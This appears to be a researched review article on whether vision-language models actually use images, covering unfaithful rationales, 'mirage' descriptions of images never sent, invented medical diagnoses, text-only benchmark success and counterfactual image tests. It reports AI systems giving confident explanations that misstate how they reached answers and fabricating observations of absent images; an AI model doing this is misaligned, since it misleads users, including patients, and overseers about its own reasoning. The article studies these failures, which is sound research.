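# When vision-language models explain images they did not use

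## How a model answers from an image, and how its explanation can be wrong

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. People use them to read charts and documents, answer questions about photographs, interpret medical scans and operate computer screens. When a user asks about a picture, the model usually gives an answer and a rationale, the reasons it writes for that answer, which tend to cite things in the picture.

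A vision-language model's answer sometimes depends on the image and sometimes comes from the text prior, which is what the model would predict from the question's wording and its stored knowledge without the image. Researchers call an answer or explanation visually grounded when it depends on what the image shows. Grounded and ungrounded outputs can match word for word because of how these models produce text.

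### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding. To process a picture, it needs the picture in the same format. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design in three parts. A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts each vector into the kind of embedding the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the embedded question as one sequence. Each word of the reply can draw on the patches, the question, or both.

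Lee and colleagues connected an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. Because the language model's weights did not change, the system shows unusually clearly what the text side contributes. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions that come with images, it scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing scores 12.2%. The question text therefore accounted for about 30 points above chance, and the images added 14.5 more. On the older MMMU benchmark, the images raised the accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7% because they contain data that the questions do not repeat. The art score fell from 63.3% to 56.7% with the images, but with 805 questions across about thirty subjects, that drop is only about two questions.

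Other models vary the design. LLaVA, an early open model introduced by Liu, Li and colleagues in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. Side channels also add features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. The team first trained the projector alone, then all the parts together. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the later Qwen3.5 learned natively from interleaved text, images and video.

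### One generator for the answer and the reasons

All of these models write their output in the same way, one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already on the page:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid V,Q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i \mid V,Q,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here V is the image, Q is the question and x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token of the reply. The answer "yellow" and the sentence "the peel is bright yellow" both come from this formula. The model has no separate part that writes explanations, so no component records what led to the answer and passes that record to such a part.

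A model's rationale can influence its answer only if the model writes the rationale first, and even then it may not. If the model writes the answer first, it generates the rationale with that answer already in its context, so the rationale is a post-hoc justification.

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two 7-billion-parameter models the same prompts and changed only whether the answer or the explanation came first. On easy questions that combine a photo with everyday knowledge, one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, gave the same answer in both orders 91.5% of the time. A second task asks whether a photo supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Where the photo contradicts the sentence, agreement fell to 58.1%, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.2 when it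 explained first and 52.1 when it answered first.

Large discrepancies of this sort don't seem to justify Liang and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations have no causal tie to the decision. If written reasons do influence the answer, then putting them first should change some answers. Agreement between the two orders proves little either. On one image-matching task, LLaVA made the same choice in both orders 98.7% of the time and was right 0.8% of the time, because it almost always picked the first image.

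### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a ripe banana and asks what colour it is. The model replies that it is yellow, because the peel is bright yellow with a few brown spots. The user can see both in the photo, so the rationale is plausible and true. Now suppose the model would also have replied "yellow" to a photo of a green banana. Then the colour of the peel did not determine the answer, and the rationale is unfaithful even though it describes the photo correctly.

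Reading more carefully would not help this user. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by people who see the explanations don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct outputs, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample to a claim of perfect faithfulness.

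An intervention can test whether an explanation is faithful. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) proposes altering the evidence that a rationale cites and checking whether the answer and the rationale change accordingly. The answer may stay the same if the rest of the picture still supports it, as long as the explanation stops citing evidence that is no longer there.

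### Four cases that look alike

The banana reply can arise in at least four ways. In each row below, the model outputs "Yellow. The peel is bright yellow with a few brown spots."

| Case | What the user attached | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceived image | A green banana in warm light | The model used the photo and got the colour wrong |
| Invented detail | A plain yellow banana | The colour came from the photo, the spots did not |
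| Mirage | Nothing | The model described a photo that does not exist |
| Text prior with visual reasons added | A yellow banana with brown spots | The output is true, but the answer did not depend on the photo |

A model can answer wrongly because it misperceived the image or because a prior overrode what it perceived correctly, and the two are easy to confuse. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to distinguish them with fill-in-the-blank captions. One reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the photo shows women playing soccer while men play volleyball. A model that fills in "volleyball" may have missed the soccer, so they also asked whether somebody was playing soccer. In cases where four models stuck to the wrong word that the text alone suggested, the models still confirmed the correct evidence 64% to 93% of the time. This suggests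 that the models often had the evidence and did not use it. But the correct answer to this kind of question is always "yes", and the same models were right only 16% to 30% of the time when the correct answer was "no", as with "Are the women playing volleyball?" Some of the apparent recognition may therefore be a tendency to agree.

Most people use "hallucination" to mean invented detail. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, gives the example of a model that attributes a tilted shelf in a photo to an earthquake. The shelf does tilt, but nothing in the photo suggests an earthquake.

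The term "mirage" comes from *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), and means a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Unlike a hallucination, which adds something false to a real image, a mirage describes an image that was never there, though the model's answer can still be right.

The last case, where the model answers from a text prior, is the hardest to notice because the answer is correct. *Evidence-RL* (2026) explains that a correct answer may come from the relevant part of the image, from language and world knowledge, or from irrelevant parts of the image that happen to correlate with the answer. Comparing the output with the photo can reveal the wrong colour and the invented spots, but it reveals no error in the text-prior case, which is also scored as correct when accuracy is measured.

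### Why training permits this

During training, the model receives an image, a question and a reference reply, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the reference tokens more likely. The loss is the negative logarithm of their probability, averaged over the data, and has no term for whether that probability came from the image or the text.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much a model loses by ignoring the image. Let A be the answer. The lowest average loss that any model can reach with the image is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once question and image are known. The best that a model can do from the question alone is H(A|Q). The difference is the mutual information between answer and image, given the question:

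$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)\le H(A\mid Q)$$

So the image can never save more than the uncertainty that the question leaves open. Take "What colour is the banana?" and suppose that 90% of the training photos show yellow bananas and 10% green ones. A guesser that never looks and always replies "yellow" scores 90%. The uncertainty left for the image to remove is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.14+0.33=0.47\ \text{bits},$$

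against 1 bit if yellow and green were equally common. The saving is lopsided, too. A text-only model that puts 90% on yellow pays 0.15 bits for each yellow banana and 3.32 bits for each green one, so on nine photos out of ten there is very little to gain from looking.

This argument implies that the incentive to use the image is weak, but not absent. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest possible loss uses the image as long as it carries any information about the answer. Whether training produces such a model is an empirical question. They suspect that it often doesn't, because the language model starts out with so much text training that it can predict most answers early, leaving the vision side little to learn from. How far the premise holds also depends heavily on the subject. Across their ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, images added between 1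 and 77 percentage points of accuracy.

The image matters for only some of the words in a reply. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) compared a model's loss on each word when it saw the real image and when it saw a blurred one. In LLaVA's training data, the real image cut the loss on "black" by 6.08 and on "white" by 3.59, but on "the" by only 0.03 and on "of" by 0.01. Ordinary training gives all these words equal weight, so much of what a model learns from a long, fluent rationale is how to write fluently.

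Language models that could not see the images also wrote some of the training text. To train LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 produce 158,000 conversations, descriptions and pieces of reasoning from captions and object coordinates. The answers in the conversations were phrased as though the assistant were looking at the picture. The captions were accurate, so most of this material was presumably true, but it teaches a model to present its statements as observations whether or not they came from the image. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer also leaves the model's reasons unchecked.

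Mirages also occur because ordinary training data contain no examples with missing images. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the loss therefore doesn't constrain what a model does without an image. They suggest that the model behaves as if it had filled in the most likely picture for the question and then answered about that picture. Their derivation assumes this step, and they did not observe it directly, but it would explain why mirages are so specific.

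### Language priors in the first datasets

The problem is older than the current models. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, released a large dataset of free-form questions about photographs and told the question writers to ask only things that required the image. A model that read only the question got 50.39% right, and adding the image raised this to 57.75%. People who answered without the image got 40.81%. The model presumably did better than they did because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that "yes" scored 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a". "Yes" scored so high because the question writers could see the photos and seldom asked about things that were not in them.

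Goyal and colleagues responded by pairing similar photos that gave different answers to the same question. For each question, workers looked through 24 photos similar to the original for one that changed the answer. The researchers wanted to raise the uncertainty of the answer given the question, H(A|Q), because a model could still guess from individual questions even if answers varied across the whole dataset. The average entropy of answers within each question type rose by 56%, and the best existing model's accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, including "What color is the banana?"

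Balancing left some of the prior usable, because the training and test questions still shared the same common answers. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-sorted the data so that the common answers differed between training and test. In one version, "tennis" was the most frequent sport in training and "skiing" in the test. On the balanced data, re-sorting lowered the best model's accuracy from 59.71% to 36.33% and a question-only model's from 43.01% to 15.95%. The gap between the two grew slightly, from about 17 points to 20, which means the best model had been using both the image and the prior.

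Carefully written questions can still keep the prior small. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and wrote new questions for them, some from the image alone. Without the images, six small open-weight models answered 1% to 9% of the questions correctly.

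## Tests that take the image away

An image-removal test asks a model a question about a picture without showing it the picture, then compares the result with the normal run. The small models that Singla and colleagues tested nearly always failed without the picture. But when Asadi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on some of the strongest models of 2025, the models described pictures that nobody had sent and kept most of their accuracy. The two findings are compatible, mainly because the two groups asked different kinds of questions.

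### Mirage rates

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates, floor plans and paintings. They sent each question with no image, no system prompt and no hint that anything was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

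Every current model in the study had an average rate above 60%. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a course page based on the study, lists 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The inventions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with fitting anatomical details.

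These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rates for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat apps flagged missing images more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but the attachment line removed most of that difference. In practice, software that passes images to a model may add such a line automatically, even when the upload has failed. OpenAI also tests its own models with missing images, as part of its work on training them to decline.

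An AI judge may also inflate the measured rate. Ahmed and colleagues compared two AI judges with a human audit in their own mirage experiments, and both judges overestimated the overall rate. Their setup was different, so the judges' error doesn't apply directly to Phantom-0, but only a very large error could make a small rate look like 80% or 90%.

All of these figures describe models from 2025. The closest thing to a later re-test is *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models and 19,004 samples. Its samples include unrelated, blank and noise images, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with those on Phantom-0. Nobody seems to have published a re-run on the leading models of late 2026. Asadi and colleagues found that some newer versions had higher rates than their predecessors, so the problem doesn't necessarily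 shrink with each release.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, electrocardiogram, brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology slide without providing any images. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered both. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. A patient could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis after their photo failed to upload.

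The skew towards disease is harder to interpret. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. Medical images that appear with a written diagnosis in textbooks and online case collections probably show disease more often than not, so a model that predicts the likeliest continuation would also lean towards disease. The experiment also covers only one model and one prompt. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 made the opposite error, answering a question about a non-existent chest X-ray with a report of no acute abnormality. That error could be more dangerous for someone who is ill.

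### How much accuracy survives

A mirage can contain the right answer, so Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy. Their mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They computed it for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three medical or biological and three general, two of which use video. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

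The prompts made it hard for a model to do anything but answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they instructed the model to use the image and stated that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so asking for the missing image would have violated the instructions. They also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in a separate check. This suggests the model had learned something about these benchmarks in training.

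A more basic problem is that the mirage score gives credit for luck. On VQA-RAD, a set of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a coin flip gets 50%. A model that scores 75% with the images and flips a coin without them has a mirage score of 0.67, although the text has told it nothing. Subtracting the chance rate c from both accuracies removes this effect:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{A_{\text{blind}}-c}{A_{\text{image}}-c}$$

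Here "blind" means without the image. A corrected score of 0 means the text gave the model no advantage over guessing, and a score of 1 means the images added nothing to its overall accuracy.

Correcting for guessing lowers the mirage score substantially on MicroVQA, a test of scientific reasoning with 1,042 multiple-choice questions that twelve biologists devised about microscope images (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5.1 got 456 of them (43.8%) right without the images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 0.71. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having five options, which would make the chance rate 20% and the corrected score 0.57. But some questions have only four options, and Burgess and colleagues put random guessing at 22.0%, which implies that roughly 60% of the questions have five options and the rest four. With that rate, the corrected score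 is 0.55, meaning that the text alone was enough for a little over half of what GPT-5.1 achieved beyond guessing.

Asadi and colleagues published blind counts for three models on three benchmarks, which allow the same calculation for each model-benchmark pair. The medical exam questions in MedXpertQA-MM have five options. Asadi and colleagues say that questions in their version of MMMU-Pro, the university-level benchmark, have four options, so its chance rate is higher than the 12.2% that Lee and colleagues reported for their version.

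| Benchmark and chance rate | Model | Blind | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 22% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
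| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

These numbers contradict one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. That requires a mirage score above 0.5, and Gemini 3 Pro falls short of that on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a different run than the claim. On all three benchmarks, the model that scored highest with images scored lowest without them. The counts don't show whether it relied more on the images or declined to answer more often when they were missing.

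### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model can learn to answer a benchmark's questions from text alone, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images. They used 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. On the held-out test questions, the text-only model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before fine-tuning.

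The text-only model's success is strong evidence against the benchmark. The training and test questions evidently share patterns that link wording to answers, as they did in the early datasets that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues re-sorted. The result is much weaker evidence about other models, because it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 or Gemini used the same patterns. The text-only model also had an advantage over the radiologists, because it was trained on 100,000 questions of exactly this kind and they presumably weren't. It would be useless in a clinic, because it would have no basis for giving different answers if a doctor asked the same question about two patients.

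The text-only model also explained its answers. Asadi and colleagues found its explanations comparable to the benchmark's reference explanations and to those of frontier models, and in some cases indistinguishable from them. The model had never received an X-ray, so none of the visual observations in its explanations were based on one. Training on text is therefore enough to produce plausible visual explanations, and a reader cannot tell from how convincing an explanation is whether the model used an image.

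### Telling the model to guess

Researchers have often looked for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out. They tested GPT-5.1 both ways on questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In one version, they added a note telling the model that the image had been removed and asking it to give its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the note in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

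Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When it is told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it behaves as though there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. This is possible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The note also asked for a written reason, and it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. Either change could have lowered accuracy. Asadi and colleagues say that their account of the mechanism is an inference, and they tested only one model this way.

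Whatever its cause, the drop matters to benchmark builders because asking models to guess will miss some questions they can answer without the image. For MicroVQA, Burgess and colleagues automated this kind of test. They told GPT-4o that there would be no image and had it try to answer each question. If it succeeded, it explained how, and GPT-4o then rewrote the question and the wrong options to block that strategy. One question asked about "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image of a neuron. GPT-4o correctly chose ice contamination by ruling out the other options and reasoning that ice can form round shapes. The rewritten question called the features spherical and offered air bubbles as a wrong answer.

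The procedure made the benchmark much harder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 46.8%, and other models lost similar amounts. But models could still answer many of the questions without seeing the images. When Burgess and colleagues ran seven models on the finished questions without images, accuracy dropped by only 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the seven, went from 52.8% to 49.2%.

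The images added 17.7 points for GPT-5.1, against 3.6 for the older o1 on the same benchmark. The two groups worded their prompts differently, but this probably made the difference between the models look smaller. Burgess and colleagues, who tested o1, told models to ignore any mention of an image and try their best, which is closer to asking for a guess. A similar instruction lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy without images, so with their prompt its gain from the images might have been even larger. The newer model therefore seems to have gained more from the images, at least on this benchmark.

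### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks. It runs every model without images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and tests all the models with images on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

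The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so removing three quarters of the questions doesn't show that three quarters don't need an image. If three guessers chose at random among five options, the chance that all three would miss is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the filter would remove the other 49%. With MicroVQA's actual mix of four and five options, it would remove about 52%. If the guessers were as accurate as the three models but succeeded independently of one another, it would remove 79%, slightly more than the actual 77%. The 77% is therefore what one would expect if each model had a partial advantage on many questions, such as being able to rule out an option or two. It doesn't require many questions whose wording gives the answer away. On MMMU-Pro, the same calculation predicts 85%, well above the actual 75%, so the models there succeeded on the same questions more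 often than independent guessers would.

The accuracy on the remaining questions is more informative.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

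With the images, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions right, which is worse than guessing. If the blind successes had been pure luck, these questions would be a fair sample of the benchmark, and it would have got about 61% of them right. Something steered it towards wrong options, most likely the same text cues that had misled it without the images. Part of the drop may also come from very hard questions and questions with a wrong answer key. Models fail these with or without the image, so a filter that keeps only blind failures will collect them.

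On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, the three models must have relied mostly on the images. None of them had answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly without images, but with images they got 67% to 73% right, where guessing gets 25%. The filter leaves the questions that every candidate missed in one run without images. The candidates would probably get some of these right in a second such run, so Asadi and colleagues go too far when they say that no candidate could answer the remaining questions without visual input.

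Asadi and colleagues also report that the filter changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases the second- and third-place models swapped, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. After filtering, the gap between those two models was about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to show that one sees better than the other. The filtered scores also depend on which models are in the set. Adding a fourth would remove more questions and change every model's score, so Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as absolute or comparing them with those of models outside the set.

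### Why small models collapsed on other questions

Singla and colleagues used 540 images, each with a question from its source benchmark, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four more questions for each image. The first was a harder version of the original question. The second merged several smaller questions about details of the image. The third combined the original question with similar smaller questions produced in a conversation. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone and was told not to describe or hint at what the image showed. The models being tested had to write their own answers, which another model, Qwen3-14B, compared with a reference answer.

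The six small open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions with images and 5% to 9% without them. On questions written from the image alone, they answered 10% to 42% with images and 2% to 4% without. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 8.7% on the original questions.

The answer options are probably the main reason for the contrast with Asadi and colleagues' results. Guessing gets 20% to 25% of answers right on questions with four or five options, and almost none when the answer is a number or name that has to be produced. The options can also help a model find the answer. When Burgess and colleagues gave o1 only the options from MicroVQA, with neither question nor image, it still chose correctly 37.7% of the time. On an earlier draft of the benchmark, where a model had written the wrong options with little guidance, GPT-4o scored 82.7% without images and 85.1%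 with them. It rarely gave a good answer on a subset of the biologists' questions without options.

The wording of the questions also affects how well a model can answer without the image. MicroVQA questions often describe the sample, the stain and the experiment, and many medical exam questions come with a case history. A model with broad knowledge can infer a lot from such details, but almost nothing from a question like "How many red blocks are left of the sphere?"

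The two studies also tested different models. Singla and colleagues ran the blind test only on models with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters and left out the large commercial ones because of cost. They say the effect was already clear from the small models. But larger models have learned more and might guess better, so a difference between the two studies' results could come from the models as well as the questions. Finally, an accuracy test gives no credit to a model that responds that the image is missing, so a blind score near zero can mean that the model couldn't guess the answer or that it sensibly declined to.

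Singla and colleagues conclude from the collapse in accuracy without images that their questions require the image, which seems broadly right for the models they tested. Their evidence that changing the wording exposes how much models rely on text is much weaker. Without images, accuracy collapsed on the easy original questions as well as the new ones. So the new wording didn't create the dependence on images, and the drop in accuracy from the original questions to the new ones can't be mostly due to lost text cues. With images, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on those written from the image alone. Without images, it scored only 5.2% on the original questions. Text cues might help more in combination with an image than they do alone, but they seem unlikely to account for a drop of about 40 points. The simpler explanation is that the new questions are harder.

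Some of the questions written from the image alone were also faulty. Human reviewers corrected 231 of their 540 reference answers (42.8%), compared with 12% to 22% for the other three versions. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign of difficulty. It also means that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the image available, often failed to answer its own questions correctly. Scoring used the corrected answers, but a question with an unclear answer still lowers accuracy, even for a model that reads the image well. The larger models' scores need extra caution. GPT-5 mini scores 33.3% on these questions in the main results, but its scores in the six categories, weighted by category size, average about 49%.

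In the first of two further experiments aimed at recovering the lost accuracy, Singla and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt. Average gains ranged from 8.0 to 18.5 points when the examples matched the way the question had been built, and they took this as a sign that the models had lacked grounding. But the examples were the original question or the smaller questions about the same image, with their correct answers. Those answers described part of the image in words, so the models may have improved by reading them.

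In the second experiment, Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. A reply earned 0.7 points for a correct answer and 0.3 for correct formatting, and its reasons were not checked. They froze the part of the model that encodes images and trained a separate add-on for each version of the questions, using 440 images. On the other 100 images, accuracy on the rewritten questions rose from 22.2% to 39.3%, and accuracy on those written from the image alone rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. For the two versions built from smaller questions, it rose from 26.1% to 49.4% and from 34.0% to 60.7%. On 200 questions from other sources, the untrained model scored 40.9% and the trained models scored 48.6% to 58.4%.

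Singla and colleagues say that the training reduced reliance on text, but they measured accuracy with images. That accuracy can rise because a model uses the image better, reasons better or gives its answers in the format the scoring requires. They acknowledge the formatting possibility and point to the gains on the new sources as cleaner evidence. Those gains make it less likely that the model merely adapted to its training questions, but they don't show where the improvement came from. Showing that reliance on text fell would require a separate test, such as comparing the trained and untrained models on images that contradict the expected answer.

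### What blind success says about normal use

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus concludes from Asadi and colleagues' results that these models don't understand the visual world, which is a much stronger conclusion than the results support. He predicts that jobs such as architect, cartographer and film editor are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques, and he dismisses humanoid home robots on the same grounds. His opening example is the top rank on the chest X-ray benchmark, but the model that achieved it was a text-only one trained on the benchmark's own questions. Its success shows that the benchmark is deeply flawed, but is only weak evidence about how well Gemini or GPT can see.

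Asadi and colleagues make the more careful claim that current benchmarks often can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that infers the answer from text. "We do not claim that models never use images," they write, and they add that not all high benchmark scores are invalid. The models' scores without images support their claim about benchmarks well.

Tests that take the image away can't settle what a model does when it has the image. A model that can answer a question from text alone may still use the picture when there is one. Burgess and colleagues defend MicroVQA with the example of a question about the color of the grass in a photo. A blind guess of green will often be right, but the grass might be brown, so the question still tests vision. Burgess and colleagues also reviewed 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on the benchmark with biomedical experts and traced half of them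 to misreading the image. This suggests that many of the questions models fail depend on seeing the image. A blind test can't show this because it mostly provides information about the questions that models get right.

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, that is weak evidence in a single case that it ignored the image. A model that uses a picture of a yellow banana will say "yellow", and so will one that guesses. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares answers in this way and then searches the model's internal activity for a matching signal, therefore treats the comparison as a proxy, not proof. Asadi and colleagues suggest making the comparison while a system is in use, and they argue that a system whose outputs don't meaningfully shift is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the image. Their argument is reasonable over many pictures with different correct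 answers.

A model that fails without the image doesn't necessarily use the image when it has one. A developer could train a model to decline whenever no image is attached, which would bring its mirage rate close to zero. The same model might still answer from the question alone when any image is attached, even the wrong one. To find out whether it used a particular picture, a tester has to supply a different one and see whether the answer changes.

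## Tests that change the image or contradict it in text

A counterfactual image is altered so that the correct answer to a question about it differs from the expected one. If someone edits a photo of a dog to add a fifth leg, the correct answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" changes from four to five. If a model still answers "four", the legs in the picture did not determine its answer.

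The model may still have used the rest of the picture. The question doesn't name the animal, so the model had to recognise a dog before it could supply the usual number of legs. Changing one detail can expose a model that uses the image to identify the subject and then answers from stored knowledge. A mirage score would miss this behaviour, because without the photo the model would have no dog to recognise.

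### Familiar objects with one part changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, changed one countable feature in images of familiar things. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, added stripes to shoe logos, added or removed stars on flags and rows on game boards, and removed or replaced pieces on chessboards. They then asked neutral questions, such as "Count the legs of this animal." All five models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered images was 17.1%.

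| Task | Correct | Gave the expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Two of the seven tasks measure something slightly different from the rest. The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers and half of their images are unaltered, so the 50.9% score is about what guessing would get. Without that task, the average falls to 11.4%. Each grid contains one cell that breaks the pattern. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, so a model that fills in the odd cell from its neighbours is following a regularity in the picture rather than recalling a memorised fact.

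The study offers limited evidence about how models justify such answers, because Vo and colleagues asked for a number, not reasons. When they asked two of the models how confident they were, o4-mini reported 85% on average and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported 98%. They also showed o4-mini a labelled photo of a five-legged animal as an example, and some of its replies questioned whether the label was right. As an example of a shortcut, they describe a model reasoning that the picture shows a chicken, so there must be two legs. That rationale would be wrong about the picture, but it might well be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

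Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a similar test on 16 newer models with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones; random guessing among the four options would get 25%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but on altered ones it got 47.5%, while Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, got 64.6%. Models gave the usual count about two thirds of the time when a part was missing, but only 22% to 36% of the time when there were extra parts.

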